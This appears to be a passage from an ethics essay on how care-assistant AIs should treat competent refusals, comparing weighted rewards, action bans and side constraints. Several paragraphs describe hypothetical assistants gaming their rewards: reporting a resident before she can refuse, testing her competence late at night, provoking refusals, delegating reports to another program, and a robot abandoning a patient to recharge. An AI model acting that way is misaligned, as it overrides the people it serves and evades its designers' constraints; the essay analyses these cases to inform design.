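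The resident who wants no reports "however serious the illness" rejects a different axiom, continuity. If taking the tablet is better than missing it, and missing it is better than a report, continuity requires that some gamble between taking the tablet and a report be exactly as good as missing the tablet. She would say no such gamble exists. Yet she may let the assistant remind her aloud when a visitor could overhear, and so accept a small chance that someone else finds out. Her position is consistent if she rejects only deliberate reports. The designer can represent it by banning the report and giving accidental disclosure an ordinary weight.

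A reward can't distinguish between assistants that differ only in what they would do in situations that never arise, however much history the state includes. Suppose a woman takes her tablets willingly every day. One assistant would accept a refusal, and another would ignore it. They behave identically in her home, so they earn the same reward. Abel and colleagues give a similar example of two policies that differ only in a state that never occurs, and Bowling and colleagues exclude such differences from what they count as a goal. But she could reasonably object to living with the second assistant. Skalse and Abate describe a related class of tasks, which depend on what an agent could have done as well as on what it did, and prove that a single reward typically can't express them either. In practice, the designer can train and test the assistant on simulated people who do refuse.

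### A refusal that settles the matter

*Consequentializing and Its Consequences* holds that whether one can consequentialise a theory matters less than whether one should. W. D. Ross, whose duties the Andersons borrowed, argued that breaking a promise is bad only because it is wrong, so its badness can't explain its wrongness. Portmore and others reply that reasons to act depend on reasons to prefer one outcome to another. A designer can stay out of this dispute by ranking outcomes only for convenience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seth Lazar does this so that he can apply decision theory to duties under uncertainty.

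Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, raises an objection that is harder to avoid. In Groll's example, Bob has had a stroke and won't get enough nutrition to survive without an operation to insert a feeding tube. He understands that the risks are small and the benefits large, but refuses because he doesn't think the operation is worth the risk. His doctor takes his refusal very seriously, but operates because she judges that other considerations outweigh it.

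Groll distinguishes two ways in which a person's will can be decisive. It is **substantially decisive** if it outweighs the other considerations, and **structurally decisive** if it settles the question, so that nobody is entitled to weigh it against the person's good. A competent person's will should be structurally decisive. Therefore, if the doctor leaves Bob alone because he wants her to, but only after finding that his wish outweighs the benefit, she can still fail to respect him.

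An assistant that adds up rewards is always in this doctor's position. With $w = 5$ and $h = 4$, it accepts a refusal, and the person may feel respected, but it accepts only because $w$ is one point larger than $h$.

Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, argues that it is a mistake to treat autonomy only as a benefit, because it is also a claim on others. In his example, a middle-aged woman visits her parents, who urge her to eat her broccoli over her protests. Suppose they have considered how much making her own choices contributes to her well-being, and still conclude that she would be better off eating it. Darwall thinks they have failed to respect her even if they are right, because the decision was hers to make. Any reward function that includes autonomy as one term among several weighs it against other considerations, as the parents did.

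Such a claim gives someone else what Joseph Raz calls an **exclusionary reason**, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. A soldier who receives an order has a reason to obey and also a reason not to act on his own view of the merits. *The Second Person Standpoint*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, discusses a similar case from Darwall, in which a private should do push-ups because the sergeant has the authority to demand them, whatever good they may do. Raz's version is useful to a designer because exclusion has a scope. If a refusal excludes only reasons about the person's own good, the assistant may still call someone when she has left the gas on in a shared building.

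### Can a smaller set of actions capture this?

Giving respect for a refusal a weight can't make the refusal exclude other reasons, because the weighted sum still includes them. A limit on the average number of reports can't do this either, because health still determines which refusals the assistant overrides. Banning reports after a competent refusal comes closer. The designer can make the available actions depend on the state, so that "report" is removed once the person competently refuses and restored if they consent. This fits the view in Bromwich and Millum's *The Separate Grounds of Competence* that competence includes a power to alter one's claims as well as a claim against paternalism.

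However, her health is still in the reward, so a planner will use any option the ban leaves open. If the ban begins only when she refuses, the assistant does better by reporting her before she has had a chance to refuse. With the usual numbers ($h = 20$, $w = 5$, $c = 1$ and $p = 0.4$), it loses 5 by reporting first. If it asks her first, its expected loss is 13, as under a complete ban, because she may refuse and it would have to accept that. Groll makes the corresponding point about Bob, whose doctor can't avoid the charge of paternalism by operating before Bob knows he needs the operation.

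Banning reports until she has had a chance to answer would close this loophole, but the assistant could still mention to a neighbour that she looks unwell, or test her competence late at night, when she is more likely to seem confused. The designer could instead remove her health from the reward for as long as her refusal stands, which is closer to Raz's view. But the assistant would then have the opposite incentive, to provoke refusals, because a missed dose no longer counts once she has refused. The designer has to set the value of a refusal so that the assistant neither gains nor loses by it, as with Alice's cancelled instruction about fast food.

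A reminder robot probably has no attitude towards the person, so only its behaviour matters when we judge the robot. But a care home that sets $w = 5$ has decided in advance that a resident's refusal is worth five units of her health, and she can object to the home's attitude even if the robot never reports her.

A more serious worry is that so much depends on competence. On Groll's account, the wishes of a person who lacks competence still count, but only as considerations to weigh. If the threshold is a 50% probability of competence, a refusal decides the matter at 51% but counts for only five units at 49%. *Ditching Decision Making Capacity* argues that assessments of capacity obscure what justifies giving someone the authority to decide. The law also draws a line, however, and it is hard to see how an assistant could do without one. The designer can at least make the drop smaller by giving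 considerable weight to refusals below the threshold.

### One override now or two later

If respect is an objective, more of it is better, and it can be worth overriding one refusal to prevent other overrides. Suppose that reporting someone today would spare her two reports $n$ days from now. If each report has a penalty of 5, the assistant should report her today when

$$5 < 2 \times 5\,\gamma^n, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \gamma^n > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

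If the later reports are a week away, this holds for any daily discount factor above about 0.906.

Robert Nozick, whom Brown discusses, called this kind of view a "utilitarianism of rights". For Nozick, rights are **side constraints**, which limit what someone may do in pursuit of any goal, even the goal of reducing violations of rights. On this view, one may not kill an innocent person to stop someone else from killing two.

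Defenders of minimising overrides can answer that if being overridden is bad, being overridden twice is worse. This answer is stronger in the assistant's case than in Nozick's, because the same woman suffers either one override or two, so the assistant isn't sacrificing one person for others. Since she might agree to the report, the assistant should ask her, and if she says yes, the report is no longer an override. If she says no, going ahead would still be paternalistic, because the assistant would be assuming that it knows better than she does how to protect her autonomy.

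When several people are involved, the designer can choose to count only the assistant's own overrides. An example from Darwall shows how this differs from counting everyone's. Suppose that interfering with A's choice would shock B out of interfering with C's in the same way. If interference is simply a bad outcome, you have no more reason to leave A alone than to interfere, since one interference happens either way. But if A has a claim against you, you have a reason to leave A alone that doesn't depend on what B does. The designer has to define "own" carefully. If only the assistant's own reports are penalised and it can get another program to phone the care worker, it will learn to delegate.

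This doesn't help if the two later overrides would also be the assistant's. Philosophers dispute whether a consequentialist can explain why it is wrong for someone to break a constraint once to avoid breaking it more often themselves. One reply is to make the ranking relative to time as well, so that at any moment only an override at that moment counts.

This reply makes planning inconsistent. Suppose a woman will refuse an important dose tomorrow because of its side effects. The assistant could arrange for a pharmacist to visit today and solve the problem, for a penalty of 1. A missed dose has a penalty of 20, a report made now has a penalty of 100, and a future report has none. Today the best plan is to skip the visit and report her tomorrow, for a total penalty of 0. Tomorrow, however, the report will have a penalty of 100, so the assistant will record the refusal instead and incur a penalty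 of 20, when it could have incurred only 1. The ordinary Bellman equation no longer applies, because it requires tomorrow's states to have the same value today as they will have tomorrow. An assistant that predicts its own change of plan does better, since it compares 20 with 1 and arranges the visit, but it has to treat its own future choices as events to plan around.

A ban on reporting competent refusals is simpler, because the action is unavailable both today and tomorrow, so the two plans are the same. The ban also removes most of the problem, because an assistant that can leave a refusal alone today can do the same next week and need not override someone once to stop itself from doing so twice. The weighted assistant has future overrides to prevent only because it expects to judge them worthwhile. Under the ban, a conflict remains only if every later option would break some rule.

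### The robot that leaves to recharge

Maximising a total can also look wrong when nobody has refused anything. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, describe a hospital robot that looks after three patients and uses up its battery as it moves between their rooms. It has enough power to resuscitate the patient it is with, but not to return to its charging station afterwards, and it predicts other emergencies later. If, to use invented numbers, staying saves one life and recharging saves 1.5 on average, a robot that maximises the number of lives saved will leave the patient to recharge.

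Baum and colleagues report that at least some ethicists would say the robot should stay. They add that even people who disagree shouldn't build a robot that leaves, because nobody who saw it leave would trust it. They conclude that robots need explicit constraints, and that adjusting the utilities isn't enough.

The point about trust isn't an objection to maximising itself, because a designer could include the harm from lost trust in the utilities. Baum and colleagues accept that a full moral agent would take this harm into account, but they don't think an autonomous system is one.

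Nozick's side constraints don't settle the case either. By leaving, the robot fails to help the patient but doesn't attack him, so a ban on violating rights might allow it. Forbidding the robot to leave would require a positive duty to help the patient in front of it, and patients might not want it to have that duty. Before anyone knows who will need resuscitation, each patient has a better chance of surviving if the robot recharges. If they all agreed to this in advance, leaving would be much easier to defend.

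A duty to stay would also change what the robot does before an emergency. If it has to help whenever it can, a good planner will have it recharge during quiet periods and keep some power in reserve. The hospital could also move the charging station or buy a second robot, but the robot can't choose either of these.

### Judgement before the model

Most of the replies so far add something to the model, such as a variable, a ban or a neutral value for refusals. John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) gives a reason to expect that no list of additions will be complete. McDowell argued that nobody can write down what a good person knows as a set of rules, because however careful the rules are, applying them mechanically will be clearly wrong in some cases. A good person recognises what matters in a particular situation, and philosophers call this knowledge **uncodifiable**.

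If McDowell is right, whoever describes the state in the missed-dose case as "one reminder refused" has already made much of the moral judgement. The woman may have pushed the tablet away because it makes her dizzy. The best response would then be to ask her doctor about a different medicine, but a model whose only actions are recording, reminding and reporting doesn't include that option.

McDowell's argument is strongest against explicit rules, such as the four lines that MedEthEx learned. A language model trained on a huge number of examples doesn't work through a list of rules, and it can respond to a remark about dizziness that its designers never anticipated. The argument leaves open whether such training can produce good judgement, but a designer who relies on it loses much of the ability to check in advance what the assistant will do. A medicine timer also needs less judgement than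 a companion that talks to someone all day.

Care ethics, which starts from relationships of dependence and care, leads to a similar criticism. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), Joan Tronto makes attentiveness the first element of good care, because someone has to notice a need before anyone can meet it. Another element, responsiveness, includes finding out how the person has received the care. A fixed list of states limits what an assistant can detect to what its designers expected. COACH couldn't hear the woman who kept declining soap. Although human carers also miss things, especially at night with thirty residents to look after, a carer who missed one refusal could still notice the next.

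*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences don't capture the full content of people's values. Rather than aim to satisfy preferences, it argues, an AI should follow standards that suit its social role and that the people affected would negotiate.

Cases of refused help support part of their argument, because a refusal isn't the same as a preference. A woman might refuse a tablet she would rather take, because she has promised her son to try managing without it. The assistant should respect her decision rather than her preference. Darwall suspects that theories based on preferences are popular partly because they seem to give people a kind of vote in matters that concern them. That idea is about who has the authority to decide, and a theory about what benefits people expresses it poorly.

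A defender of preferences could reply that people would negotiate these standards based on their preferences. The negotiation might also be difficult, because a standard for care robots would have to specify how hard a robot may press someone who refuses, and the groups in the Swiss nursing home disagreed about that. A designer would then have to turn the standard into states and actions, or into training examples, so the modelling problems would remain.

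The best defence of explicit models is that other people can inspect them and object to them. Anyone who reads COACH's variables can see that the list includes no reasons for refusing, while a caregiver who tends to overlook refusals leaves no such list. Baum and colleagues criticise moral rewards on similar grounds, because a robot that relies on them can justify an action only by its estimate of future reward.

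With ranked rules like their robot's, a critic can correct one thing at a time. Suppose a care assistant accepts refusals unless the person seems confused, and it calls a nurse because a woman gave an odd answer. Her daughter explains that her mother is hard of hearing, so the designer adds a rule to repeat the question when she may not have heard it. If the assistant had only a weight on reports, the daughter could still have complained that the weight was wrong, but changing it would also have affected cases unrelated to hearing.

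The daughter had to recognise poor hearing where the assistant had detected confusion, which is the kind of judgement McDowell and Tronto mean. An explicit model therefore still depends on attentive people, although it gives them a way to make their corrections last. It also has to be open to the people it affects, because if only the manufacturer can read or change the rules, the woman who lives with the assistant can't contest them any more easily than she could an opaque model.
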